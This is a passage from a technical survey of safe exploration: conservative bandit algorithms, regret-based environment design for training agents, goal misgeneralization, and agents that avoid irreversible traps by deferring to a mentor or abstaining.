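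Wu and colleagues also ran simulations with a safe arm averaging 0.5, one better arm at 0.6 and three worse ones at 0.4. With α = 0.1, Conservative UCB's average regret eventually came close to that of the same algorithm without the constraint. Having to learn the safe arm's average made little difference. Lattimore's handicapped algorithm had low regret in these tests, but it explored too much early on and broke the constraint.

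### How small the permitted loss can be

The constraint appears to avoid the extra regret in Lattimore's result only because it allows a larger loss. Over the whole horizon the agent may lose B = αμ₀T, so the extra regret from caution, KL/(αμ₀), equals KLT/B. Apart from the factor L, this is the extra regret on Lattimore's frontier. With α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, B is 500 and T/B is 20. If the designer permits a loss of 10 units, α must be 0.002 and T/B is 1,000, as in the table.

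Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid regret on the order of K/(αμ₀), even if the constraint applies only in the last round. A designer can still reduce α as the horizon T grows. If α is proportional to 1/√T, the regret from the constraint grows at about the same rate as the regret from exploring. Over a million rounds, the agent could then keep 99.8 percent of the safe total.

The penalty is higher if an adversary sets the payoffs of the unknown arms. Wu and colleagues prove a bound for that case that grows with 1/(αμ₀)², which is 400 in the example instead of 20. They leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase.

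A guarantee about expected payoffs may also be too weak for a company that has bills to pay, because an arm with a good average can still give low payoffs for many rounds in a row. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) therefore applies the constraint to the payoffs the agent actually receives. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the constraint on expected payoffs to problems where the available actions and their payoffs change from round to round, as when a website serves different visitors.

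### A baseline that explores

A constant α still lets losses grow in proportion to T. In *Best of Both Worlds*, Müller, Schneider and colleagues (2025) require a loss that stays constant however long the agent plays. They start from games like rock-paper-scissors, where the maximin strategy is to pick each move with probability 1/3. This strategy breaks even on average against any opponent, even one who always plays rock. A learning algorithm would soon start playing paper against that opponent, but it might lose on the order of √T to a cleverer one.

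Müller and colleagues show that an agent can nearly preserve a guaranteed minimum while keeping regret low. With payoffs between 0 and 1, their algorithm has expected regret of at most 1 against one comparator, chosen in advance, which can be any fixed strategy that plays each of K actions with probability at least δ. Over T rounds, its regret against every other fixed strategy is on the order of √T/δ, up to logarithms.

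This doesn't contradict Lattimore, because the agent gathers evidence by following the comparator. An agent that follows the maximin strategy in rock-paper-scissors plays paper in a third of its rounds. After 300 rounds it has seen about a hundred results for paper and lost nothing relative to the comparator. An agent that follows a deterministic safe arm sees only that arm's payoffs, so it has to depart from the comparator to observe another arm, which may lower its payoff.

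The algorithm, a version of the earlier Phased Aggression method, runs a learner similar to EXP3 alongside the comparator. In each round it follows the learner with probability w and the comparator otherwise. It starts with w = 1/R, where R = √(2T ln K)/δ bounds the learner's regret. It also estimates how every action would have done, as EXP3 does. If some fixed strategy leads the comparator by more than 2R in these estimates, the algorithm doubles w, restarts the learner and begins a new phase.

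The agent's loss stays constant because each completed phase pays for the risk in the next. Within a phase, the learner trails the best fixed strategy by at most R. When the phase ends, that strategy leads the comparator by more than 2R, so the learner leads the comparator by at least R and the agent has gained at least wR. These gains are 1 in the first phase, 2 in the second and 4 in the third. In the fourth phase the agent could lose up to 8, but it has already gained 7, so its net loss is at most 1. The same sum works for any number of phases. (The accounting uses estimated payoffs, so the guarantee holds on average and a single run can lose more.)

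The transition can be very slow. Suppose the agent plays a million rounds against an opponent who always plays rock, with 0 for a loss, 0.5 for a tie and 1 for a win. R is then about 4,450. Paper earns 0.5 more per round than the comparator, so each phase lasts about 17,800 rounds. The agent needs thirteen phases, or about 230,000 rounds, before it follows the learner completely. With a horizon of 10,000 rounds, it would be following the learner only 7 percent of the time at the end.

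In Müller and colleagues' experiments, the transition came much sooner than these worst-case settings suggest. They tested a version of the algorithm over 1,000 rounds of Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Against an opponent who always bet with the lowest card, the maximin strategy gained nothing, and a standard learning algorithm lost money before it began to win. The combined algorithm at first did about as well as the maximin strategy and then exploited the opponent almost as well as possible. An adaptive opponent could return to maximin play, so the agent can't count on such winnings against everyone.

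### Why this does not free the safe arm

The maximin strategy in Kuhn poker never takes certain actions, so Müller and colleagues restrict the algorithm to the actions that the strategy does take. The agent keeps its constant bound on losses but can exploit an opponent only through those actions. If the maximin strategy is a single safe arm, the agent can play only that arm.

The designer could instead choose a comparator that occasionally plays the unknown arm, but this lowers the guarantee. If the unknown arm is worse than the safe arm by 0.3 per round, a comparator that plays it in 5 percent of 10,000 rounds loses 150 units relative to the safe arm. To keep this loss constant as the number of rounds T grows, the comparator's probability δ of playing the unknown arm has to shrink in proportion to 1/T. Müller and colleagues prove that constant regret against the comparator can force regret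 on the order of √(T/δ) against some other strategy. With δ = 1/T this is on the order of T, and the agent again learns almost nothing.

The result is therefore most useful where playing safe involves randomizing, as it does in many games. It can also help a company whose current policy already varies its actions, because the agent can learn from that variation while giving up at most a constant amount.

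### Closing the gap and allowing for delay

Müller and colleagues left a gap between their upper bound, √T/δ, and their lower bound, √(T/δ). *Prudent-Banker* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) closes this gap up to logarithmic factors while keeping constant regret against the comparator. For δ = 0.01 and a million rounds, the upper bound falls from about 100,000 to about 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The earlier proof allows for every estimated payoff being as large as 2/δ, whereas the new one uses the fact that such large estimates are rare.

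Their algorithm also handles delayed payoffs, which are common in medical treatment. Delay makes the saved margin unreliable. The agent might repeat a harmful action many times before the first bad result comes in, and its records could meanwhile make the comparator look worse than it is. If the agent then doubled w, it would be relying on gains it had never made.

Prudent-Banker therefore requires a larger lead before it relies more on the learner. The extra amount depends on D, the sum of the delays over all rounds. Since the agent can't know D in advance, it starts with a low estimate. Whenever the observed delays exceed the estimate, the agent raises it and starts again with a small w. The regret against the comparator is on the order of log D, and the regret against any fixed strategy is on the order of √(T/δ) + √(D/δ), up to logarithmic factors. If every payoff in a million rounds arrives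 100 rounds late, D is 100 million and the second term is ten times the first. Hu and colleagues prove that an agent with this level of safety can't avoid such additional regret in general.

The experiments ran for 50,000 rounds with 100 arms whose payoffs changed over time. The comparator played the best fixed arm about 90 percent of the time and each of the others with probability 0.001. The algorithm's loss relative to this comparator stayed bounded with and without delays. Conservative UCB had slightly lower regret against the best fixed arm, but only because the experimenters had made that arm its default, which requires knowing the payoffs in advance.

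## Choosing training environments by worst payoff or by worst regret

Researchers have compared the two criteria by training agents in environments that a second system generates. The agent is usually a neural network that improves by *reinforcement learning*, in which it acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat well-rewarded actions. The designer specifies a family of environments, such as all mazes on a grid, but leaves open details such as the positions of the walls. Each way of filling in these details is a *level*, which corresponds to a state. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) named the automatic choice of training levels *unsupervised environment design* in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*.

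Here the criterion determines which environments an agent trains on, not how it explores within them. In most of the experiments below, the agent explores using the same standard learning algorithm under either criterion. The choice of environments can still affect what the agent learns about exploring. Suppose the environments were the two states of the two-arm bandit. A system that minimized the agent's payoff would pick the bad state whenever the agent tried the unknown arm, so the agent would end up on the safe arm. A system that maximized regret would also pick the good state, so the agent would have to try the unknown arm to do well.

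### Impossible mazes

Dennis and colleagues match three ways of choosing levels to three classical decision rules. *Domain randomization* draws levels at random, which amounts to treating all states as equally likely. A *minimax adversary* is a network that learns to generate levels where the learner's reward is low, which corresponds to Wald's maximin rule. Their own method, PAIRED, follows Savage's minimax regret rule.

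In a maze, the simplest way to minimize the learner's reward is to wall off the goal. The learner then gets 0 whatever it does, so it learns nothing. If the family of mazes contains one like this, every policy has the same worst-case reward of 0, as with the table of zeros in the adversarial bandit.

An adversary that maximizes regret gains nothing by walling off the goal, because no policy can then earn any reward and regret is 0. It has to find a maze that some policy can solve but the learner can't.

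### How PAIRED estimates regret

To calculate regret, the adversary needs to know the best attainable reward, which nobody knows for a newly generated maze. PAIRED therefore trains a second agent, the *antagonist*, alongside the learner, or *protagonist*. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary generates a level.
2. Both agents play it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's highest reward minus the protagonist's average reward.
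4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this estimate, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

If the reward includes a bonus for speed, the antagonist earns more on easier levels. The adversary then does best by choosing the easiest level that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that level, the adversary has to find a harder one, so the difficulty rises with the protagonist's ability.

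Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist has a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly do as well as possible against the protagonist. Training may never reach such an equilibrium. If the adversary and the antagonist don't coordinate, an equilibrium guarantees only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which is a low bar if the antagonist is weak.

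### Succeeding wherever success is possible

Another theorem gives a reason a designer might want a minimax regret policy. The theorem assumes that every reward counts either as a success, between S_min and S_max, or as a failure, between F_min and F_max. Rewards within each class must differ by less than C = S_min − F_max, the gap between the worst success and the best failure. The theorem also assumes that some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

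The policy that succeeds on every solvable level has regret below C everywhere, because it can only miss a better success on a solvable level or a better failure on an unsolvable one. Any policy that fails on a solvable level has regret of at least C there, so every minimax regret policy succeeds on all solvable levels.

Maximin has no such property, as a small example by Dennis and colleagues shows. Here a payoff of 75 or more is a success.

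| Policy | Level 1 | Level 2 | Lowest payoff | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| B | 100 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Maximin picks A, which never succeeds, to avoid losing 1 on a level where no policy can succeed.

Maximizing the average can fail too. In another of their examples, one policy gets 75 on each of five levels, while five others each get 0 on a different level and 100 on the other four. The risky policies average 80 if the levels are equally likely, so domain randomization favors them. If the agent can't randomize, minimax regret favors the reliable policy, whose largest regret is 25 instead of 100. An agent that can randomize could pick one of the five risky policies at random. It would then average 80 on every level and reduce its largest regret to 20, even though it would fail a fifth of the time. The theorem doesn't rule out such occasional failures.

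### Results in mazes

In the main experiments, the adversary placed the agent, the goal and up to 50 walls on a 13-by-13 grid. The agent could see only a 5-by-5 area. Dennis and colleagues then tested the agents on hand-designed mazes, with ten trials for each of five training runs. The table shows how often the agents reached the goal in the two hardest mazes.

| Test maze | PAIRED | Minimax adversary | Domain randomization |
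|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

The PAIRED agents still failed most of these trials, and the methods differed much less on simple layouts. In a separate test, the adversary could push on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Once the minimax adversary was allowed its full strength, it drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible.

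PAIRED can also get stuck on impossible mazes if it starts with too many of them. When Dennis and colleagues let the adversary build mazes tile by tile, the average path that agents learned to solve was about 2 steps long instead of about 15. They suspect that the untrained adversary mostly built impossible mazes this way, so neither agent could reach the goal and the estimated regret gave the adversary nothing to learn from.

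In a later experiment, reported in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025), an adversary stored the levels on which the agent earned the lowest payoff and trained the agent on those. About 18 percent of randomly generated mazes were unsolvable, but in most runs about 80 percent of the stored ones were. The agents did not become capable even on ordinary levels.

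Maximin can still work if something else excludes impossible levels. In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes both the levels and the policies as computer programs. The system looks for levels with the lowest success rate, then mixes the policies to maximize the worst success rate over all the levels so far. It relies on handwritten checks to reject infeasible mazes. If every remaining level has a policy that always solves it, the best attainable success rate is 1 on every level, so maximin and minimax regret agree, as they do whenever the best payoff is the same in every state. Sygkounas and colleagues suggest using regret in future work to avoid unsolvable levels.

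### When the largest regret cannot fall further

Training on the levels with the highest regret assumes that the learner can reduce it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives an example where it can't. In a T-shaped maze, the goal is on the left or the right, and the agent can't see which. It gets 1 if it chooses correctly and −1 if it doesn't. The best it can do is flip a coin, which averages 0, so its regret is 1 whichever side the goal is on.

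Suppose the family also includes ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 0.9 and failing gives 0. Regret in these mazes is at most 0.9, below the regret of 1 that remains in the T-maze, so the adversary keeps choosing T-mazes even though the agent can learn nothing more from them. A policy that flips a coin in the T-maze has a largest regret of 1 whether it solves every ordinary maze or stands still in all of them, so minimax regret ranks the two policies equally. Beukman and colleagues call this problem *regret stagnation*.

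Their remedy selects among the tied policies by solving a series of games:

1. Find a minimax regret policy and note which levels the adversary used.
2. Fix the policy's behavior after every history that could occur on those levels.
3. Remove those levels and minimize the largest regret on the rest, changing only the behavior that is still free.
4. Repeat until the adversary has used every level.

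The result is still a minimax regret policy for the original problem, and no step raises the largest regret on the remaining levels. The procedure resembles Kosoy's refinement of maximin, which also chose among tied policies by considering situations that the worst case leaves out. Because behavior from earlier steps is fixed, the procedure can miss a policy that would do better on the remaining levels by responding differently to histories they share with the earlier ones.

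Beukman and colleagues implement an approximate version called ReMiDi. They compare it with *prioritized level replay*, which generates random levels, stores those with the highest regret and trains the agent on them. In one test, the agent must pull the correct one of 64 levers, gaining 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The adversary can hide the answer, but gains and losses are then ten times larger. Guessing averages about −9.7 on these levels, where the best possible score is 10, so the regret is about 19.7. When the answer is visible, regret can't exceed 2. Prioritized level replay therefore trained the agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers, and the agent failed even when the answer was visible. ReMiDi did equally well on hidden answers, at about one success in 64, and always chose correctly when the answer was visible.

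In another test, simulated robots had to learn to walk, but the adversary could instead make them guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. Across four types of robot, walking scores ranged from 193 to 344 with ReMiDi and from −50 to 126 with ordinary regret-based training. Training against an adversary that minimized payoff gave scores from −49 to 148, only slightly higher than ordinary regret-based training, because this adversary also concentrated on the guessing task.

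Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce stagnation, and they acknowledge that it was not a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to earlier methods measuring regret inaccurately, so better measurements could make stagnation more common. Their algorithm also has to determine whether a history could have occurred on an earlier level, which may be impractical in complex environments.

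### Learning the wrong goal

Choosing levels by regret may also help with *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designer did not intend. Abdel Sadek and colleagues give the example of a mouse trained to find cheese in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. The mouse might learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese.

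Ordinary training hardly penalizes this mistake. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1 percent of the training levels, always going to the corner lowers the average reward by at most 0.01. In general, training may not correct a policy with the wrong goal if the share of such levels is no larger than the error that training leaves in the average reward. If the cheese is usually elsewhere after training, the same policy may fail most of the time.

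Under minimax regret, rare levels count as much as common ones because the adversary can choose them at any frequency. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its average reward is within ε of the best attainable for any mixture of levels in the family. This result assumes that the agent can see the whole level, so that a single policy can be optimal in every level. If part of the level is hidden, the bound grows by the regret that no policy can avoid, as in the T-maze. The designer must also be able to generate the rare levels and reward the right behavior in them.

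The experiments used three grid worlds and varied the share of revealing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. With domain randomization, the mouse learned the wrong goal unless the cheese was away from the corner in about 10 percent of levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded when the share was 1 percent. The strongest method combined exact regret with ACCEL, a version of level replay that also makes small changes to stored levels. It was robust in all three worlds at every share above zero. In a world where the cheese usually sat on a dish, agents trained on random levels were less robust even after 1.5 billion steps than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million.

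Most of the regret-based methods also failed when revealing levels became too rare for the adversary to find. When there were none, ACCEL succeeded only if its changes to existing levels could create them, for example by moving the cheese.

In the third environment, the mouse collects keys to open chests. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so picking up every key was useful, whereas the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests. Without exact values, the algorithm estimated regret as the highest reward it had ever seen on a level minus the agent's current average. The agent rarely got high rewards by chance when chests were scarce, so the estimate was too low on levels like those in the test. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization.

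### Estimating regret in larger systems

Computing exact regret requires the optimal policy, which is rarely available outside small test worlds. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) find in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that common estimates of regret favor levels the agent already solves. One of these estimates is high when the agent does better than it predicted, which is more likely on an easy level than on a hard one.

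Their alternative measures lost opportunities. Suppose an agent expects a reward of 0.3 at the start of a maze, reaches a corridor from which it expects 0.8, and then takes a wrong turn. If those expectations are accurate and the maze involves no chance, some policy could have earned at least 0.8, so the agent's regret is at least 0.5. But an agent with inflated expectations would also give impossible levels a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This excludes impossible levels, but also solvable ones that are still too hard for the agent, where its true regret may be highest.

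*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) replaces regret with *learnability*, which is p(1 − p) for a level the agent solves with probability p. Learnability is easy to estimate and is highest for levels the agent solves half the time. But an agent that guesses at random in the T-maze also succeeds half the time, so the T-maze gets the highest score even though the agent has nothing left to learn there.

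Language models can use hints to estimate regret. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes training environments as programs, adds a hint to each, and learns to solve them. The estimated regret is the model's average reward with the hint minus its average reward without it. An impossible task has an estimated regret of zero because the hint doesn't help. A hint that revealed something the agent had no way of finding out would bring back the T-maze problem, though the instructions for writing hints forbid giving the exact answer.

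This training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's average score on eight reasoning, mathematics, science and coding tests from 50.2 to 58.3. The score rose to 55.9 with a reward based on how far success departed from its recent average, and to 53.0 with training on a fixed set of hand-built environments. The comparison doesn't isolate regret, which made up only 40 percent of the reward for writing environments. The other 60 percent favored tasks that the model solved between 40 and 60 percent of the time. In two smaller models, the estimated regret was below zero for long periods, yet scores rose by more than 5 points. Liu and colleagues note that they have not proved their method produces an optimal sequence of training tasks.

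Even an exact measure of regret can't separate disappointing outcomes from harmful ones, a distinction that matters for safety. An agent that adds 5 units of value when it could have added 10 has the same regret as one that destroys 5 units when it could have left things as they were. For this reason, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue against comparing an agent's result with the best attainable one. They also reject comparisons with the worst attainable result, because that is what a malicious agent would produce, rather than one with a mistaken goal. They propose measuring harm relative to the value that would result if nobody deployed the agent, and judging its severity by how much of the benefit of past human activity the agent undoes.

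## Exploration when mistakes cannot be undone

In the bandit problems, a bad trial reduced the agent's reward by a limited amount, and the agent could still choose the safe arm in the next round. In other environments, a single action can ruin everything that follows. A *trap* is an action whose bad consequences can never be undone.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates traps with two possible worlds. In the first, an agent that starts by moving left goes to Heaven, where it gets the best payoff in every later round, while an agent that starts by moving right goes to Hell, where it gets the worst. In the second world, the destinations are swapped.

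Suppose Heaven pays 1 per round, Hell pays 0, and 100 rounds follow the move. An agent that moves left with probability q has a regret of 100(1 − q) if Heaven is on the left and 100q if it is on the right. The larger of these is at least 50, so no policy has low regret in both worlds. The agent learns which world it is in only after the move, when it has no decisions left to make. The regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

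Maximin does no better than minimax regret here. The best attainable payoff is the same in both worlds, so both rules prescribe the same policy, a coin flip.

### Agents that never stop exploring

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes two common ways around the problem: assuming that the environment has no traps, or dividing the agent's life into episodes and returning it to the start after each one. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) adds a third, which is to measure regret only from the agent's current situation onward. An agent in Hell is doing as well as possible by that measure, since every action there has the same payoff. External regret has the same weakness against opponents that react to the agent.

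An agent that meets such a standard can be dangerous to itself. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, consider agents that eventually act as well as possible from wherever they are, in every computable environment. Such an agent can never permanently stop trying an action, because in some computable environment the abandoned action would later lead to near-perfect rewards. EXP3 keeps retesting its arms for a similar reason.

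Cohen and colleagues assume that the true environment never offers near-perfect rewards forever. They prove that every event either happens at some point or becomes impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or so restricted that it can no longer destroy itself.

### A single button

The two criteria lead to different choices if the agent has a safe alternative to the trap. Suppose the agent can press a button or leave it alone. Leaving it alone gives a payoff of s per round, where s is between 0 and 1. Pressing it permanently changes the payoff to 1 in a good world or 0 in a bad one, and the agent can learn which world it is in only by pressing.

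If the agent presses at the start with probability p, its expected payoff per round in the bad world is s(1 − p). A maximin agent therefore never presses if s is above 0. The regret per round is (1 − p)(1 − s) in the good world and ps in the bad one. These are equal at p = 1 − s, so with s = 0.9 a minimax regret agent presses with probability 0.1.

In the two-arm bandit, a longer horizon made the loss from a few trials negligible. Here it multiplies the possible gain and loss equally, so p stays the same. The agent could also leave the button alone for the first 90 of 100 rounds and then press it with certainty. It would miss 0.1 in each of 90 rounds in the good world, or lose 0.9 in each of ten rounds in the bad one. Its regret is 9 in either world, the same as if it had pressed at the start with probability 0.1. Minimax regret ranks the two policies equally because the calculation ignores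 everything after the last round. A designer who cares about permanent harm has to count the harm that continues after the agent's horizon ends.

Now let the bad outcome pay −L per round instead of 0. The regret in the bad world becomes p(s + L), and the minimax regret probability is

p = (1 − s) / (1 + L).

The table shows the results for s = 0.9.

| Payoff after pressing in the bad world | Probability of pressing | Largest regret per round |
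|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.09 |
| −1 | 5% | 0.095 |
| −100 | 0.1% | 0.0999 |
| −10,000 | 0.001% | 0.099999 |

The probability of pressing the button falls as the stakes rise, but it never reaches zero. If a thousand agents each faced their own button with L = 100 and randomized independently, the chance that at least one of them pressed would be about 63 percent.

Never pressing the button has a largest regret of 0.1, and with L = 100 the best mixture of pressing and not pressing lowers it by only 0.0001. A designer who forbids the button therefore gives up very little, even by the standard of minimax regret.

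### Unlimited harm and the payoff scale

If the designer can't put any limit on L, both rules again lead to the same choice. Any fixed chance of pressing the button then has unlimited regret, while never pressing it has a regret of 0.1, so a minimax regret agent never presses the button. But if the gain could also be arbitrarily large, every policy would have unlimited regret, and minimax regret would give no reason to choose one over another.

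For finite harms, the answer depends on the numbers the designer assigns to outcomes. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number or adding the same amount to each leaves p unchanged, but other changes can affect it greatly. For example, many learning algorithms need payoffs between 0 and 1, and a designer might meet this requirement by recording every negative payoff as 0. With L = 100, this would raise the agent's probability of pressing from 0.001 to 0.1.

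A maximin agent doesn't need such precise numbers here, since it rejects the button whenever the bad outcome is worse than s. So it also rejects a button that might either raise the payoff from 0.9 to 1,000 or lower it by 0.001. A minimax regret agent would press that button with probability close to 1.

Rare catastrophes also weaken the guarantees of bandit algorithms. EXP3's regret bound is proportional to the range of the payoffs. For two arms and a million rounds, the bound is about 1,665 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1. If a catastrophe lowers the payoff by a million, the bound rises to about 1.7 billion, and an agent could suffer more than a thousand catastrophes without exceeding it.

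One remedy is to let the agent check some actions before carrying them out, in a simulation or with a human reviewer. The probability of a check is the action's expected catastrophic loss divided by a cap, say 10, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 1 million. If an action has a one-in-a-million chance of causing it, the expected loss is 1 and the agent checks a tenth of the time. If the chance is 1 in 100,000 or more, the agent always checks. No unchecked action has an expected catastrophic loss above 10, so the learning algorithm can work with this smaller range. Regret and the number of checks can both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, however large the catastrophic loss is.

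This requires risk estimates that are never too low and, taken together, not much too high. Checking must be harmless, and at least one arm must carry no risk. The agent must therefore know something about the danger before encountering it.

### A pessimistic agent with a mentor

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, build the caution into the decision rule. Their agent assigns probabilities to many models of the world and updates them by Bayes's rule, but it chooses by maximin among the more plausible ones. It also has a mentor, such as a human, who can act in its place. In every round it takes these steps:

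1. Collect the most probable models until together they account for more than a share β of the total probability, such as 95 percent.
2. Find the policy whose lowest expected reward across these models is highest. This lowest reward is the policy's *pessimistic value*.
3. Draw one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their probabilities, and calculate what that mentor would earn in that world.
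4. If this exceeds the pessimistic value by more than a random margin, or if the pessimistic value is zero, let the mentor act. Otherwise follow the policy from step 2.

The share β thus settles when a model has become too improbable to consider, which maximin alone leaves open.

In the long run, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also surpass the mentor. In one example, heads gives a reward of 1, tails gives 1/2, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

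The safety theorem covers any event that has never happened before and that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. A β close enough to 1 makes it very likely that the agent will never be the first to cause such an event. Nobody has to describe the event to the agent, because its models include a copy of the true world in which all rewards drop to zero forever once the event happens. Until then the copy and the true model make the same predictions, so no evidence can favor one over the other. If β is high enough, the copy stays in the set from step 1. Causing the event then has a pessimistic value of zero, so the agent does something else or calls the mentor.

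The probability that this protection fails is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w),

where w is the initial probability of the true model and c is the copy's initial probability divided by w. If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the bound at 1 percent requires β = 0.9999999. Letting the mentor act alone for a while at the start can raise w considerably.

The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones, so an agent pessimistic enough to avoid an unprecedented disaster will probably also avoid producing an unprecedented benefit of equal complexity. The proof also assumes that the agent's models include the true world, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models.

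The pessimistic agent's performance depends more on the mentor than on the pessimism. Cohen and colleagues designed another agent, Mentee, which leaves its exploration to a mentor and asks the mentor more often when it expects to learn more. Like the pessimistic agent, Mentee is guaranteed in the long run to do at least as well as the mentor and to ask less and less often. The pessimistic rule adds protection against unprecedented events.

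### Delegating actions that might be traps

Kosoy's agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and how a human advisor behaves in it. At regular intervals, the agent draws a hypothesis according to the current probabilities and starts to follow the best policy for it, rather than planning for the worst case. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold. Before each action, the agent checks whether the advisor might take that action under every hypothesis still on the list, and if not, it delegates the choice to the advisor.

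In the Heaven and Hell example, suppose the agent draws the hypothesis that left leads to Heaven. Under the other hypothesis the advisor would never move left, so the agent delegates. The advisor moves left, which rules out the other hypothesis, and the agent needs no more help.

The agent discounts future rewards, which gives it an effective horizon of H rounds. Its regret is on the order of H^(3/4), and it delegates on the order of H^(1/4) times. For a horizon of a million rounds, these are about 32,000 and 32, ignoring constants. But the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, two actions and an advisor who takes the best action at least a tenth of the time, the regret bound falls below the largest possible regret only when the horizon exceeds about 28 million rounds, even if the theorem's one unspecified constant is only 1.

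The guarantee requires what Kosoy calls a sane advisor, who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of taking the best action in any situation. The advisor needn't be skilled. Someone who picks arms at random would qualify in an ordinary bandit, which has no traps. The agent can do far better than this advisor, because its regret is small relative to the best policy. The guarantee also requires that the true environment and the advisor's true behavior match one of the listed hypotheses.

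### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A finite list of hypotheses is a strong requirement. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces it with an assumption called *local generalization*. Under this assumption, if a mentor's action is safe in one situation, taking it in a similar situation is nearly as safe as doing what the mentor would do there.

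In one model of this problem, an action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, which the agent never sees. The agent tries to maximize the product of its payoffs over all rounds, which is its chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether. Its regret is a mentor's chance of doing so minus its own. This regret must approach zero as the horizon grows, whereas in an ordinary bandit only the average regret per round must do so.

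Similarity alone is not enough for this. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the agent asks for help in only a vanishing share of rounds, its worst-case regret approaches 1, the highest possible. In their construction, situations are numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into many short sections, each with its own safe action. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million rounds, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. Each wrong action can carry at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of surviving is roughly 1 in 77,000, while a mentor who knew the safe actions would certainly survive.

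The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where no mistake is catastrophic. The algorithm keeps a weight for each policy the mentor might have, much as EXP3 keeps one for each arm, and uses the weights to pick an action. If the current situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor took that action, the agent asks the mentor for help. Learning the mentor's policy makes mistakes rare, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the danger of each one. Both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks then approach zero.

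Most tasks require an agent to earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics* extends the result to such tasks, in environments with unlimited possible situations and no resets. It measures regret against a mentor who starts from the same point and follows a separate trajectory, so an agent in Hell has a large regret if the mentor would have reached Heaven. The proof builds on the earlier guarantee. If the agent's mistakes add a total of R to its chance of ending up somewhere worse, they reduce its reward by at most about T × R over T rounds. Since R approaches zero as T grows, the regret per round does too.

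Over T rounds, the regret and the number of questions are both on the order of T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million rounds would ask about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten, or roughly one every two rounds. The agent must also measure similarity perfectly, which amounts to always recognizing an unfamiliar situation. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to do this and that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

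These results measure regret against a mentor rather than against the best policy. In the Heaven and Hell example, any agent that acts alone has regret of at least half the horizon against the best policy. An agent that asks a mentor before its first move has no regret relative to that mentor, but if the mentor is only guessing, following its advice may lead the agent to Hell.

### Limits on what the agent may try

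Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, ask what an agent can do without a mentor. In every round, the agent sees a situation and either abstains, which always gives a reward of 0, or commits to a policy that works well in familiar situations. Committing gives a reward of at most 1, but the reward can be arbitrarily negative, so a maximin agent would always abstain.

If the payoff from committing changes at a limited rate as situations become less familiar, the agent can estimate how bad a mistake could be before making it. The agent draws a boundary around the familiar situations and always abstains outside it. Inside the boundary, it divides the situations into small groups and commits in each group until it finds that committing there does harm. The boundary expands slowly with the horizon T, in proportion to ln T, because an agent with more rounds can absorb larger losses.

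For any fixed distribution of situations, the regret per round goes to zero, but learning can take a long time. Always abstaining has a regret of at most T over T rounds. Even if a single number describes each situation, the proven bound on the learner's regret, ignoring constants, doesn't fall below T until about 24 million rounds.

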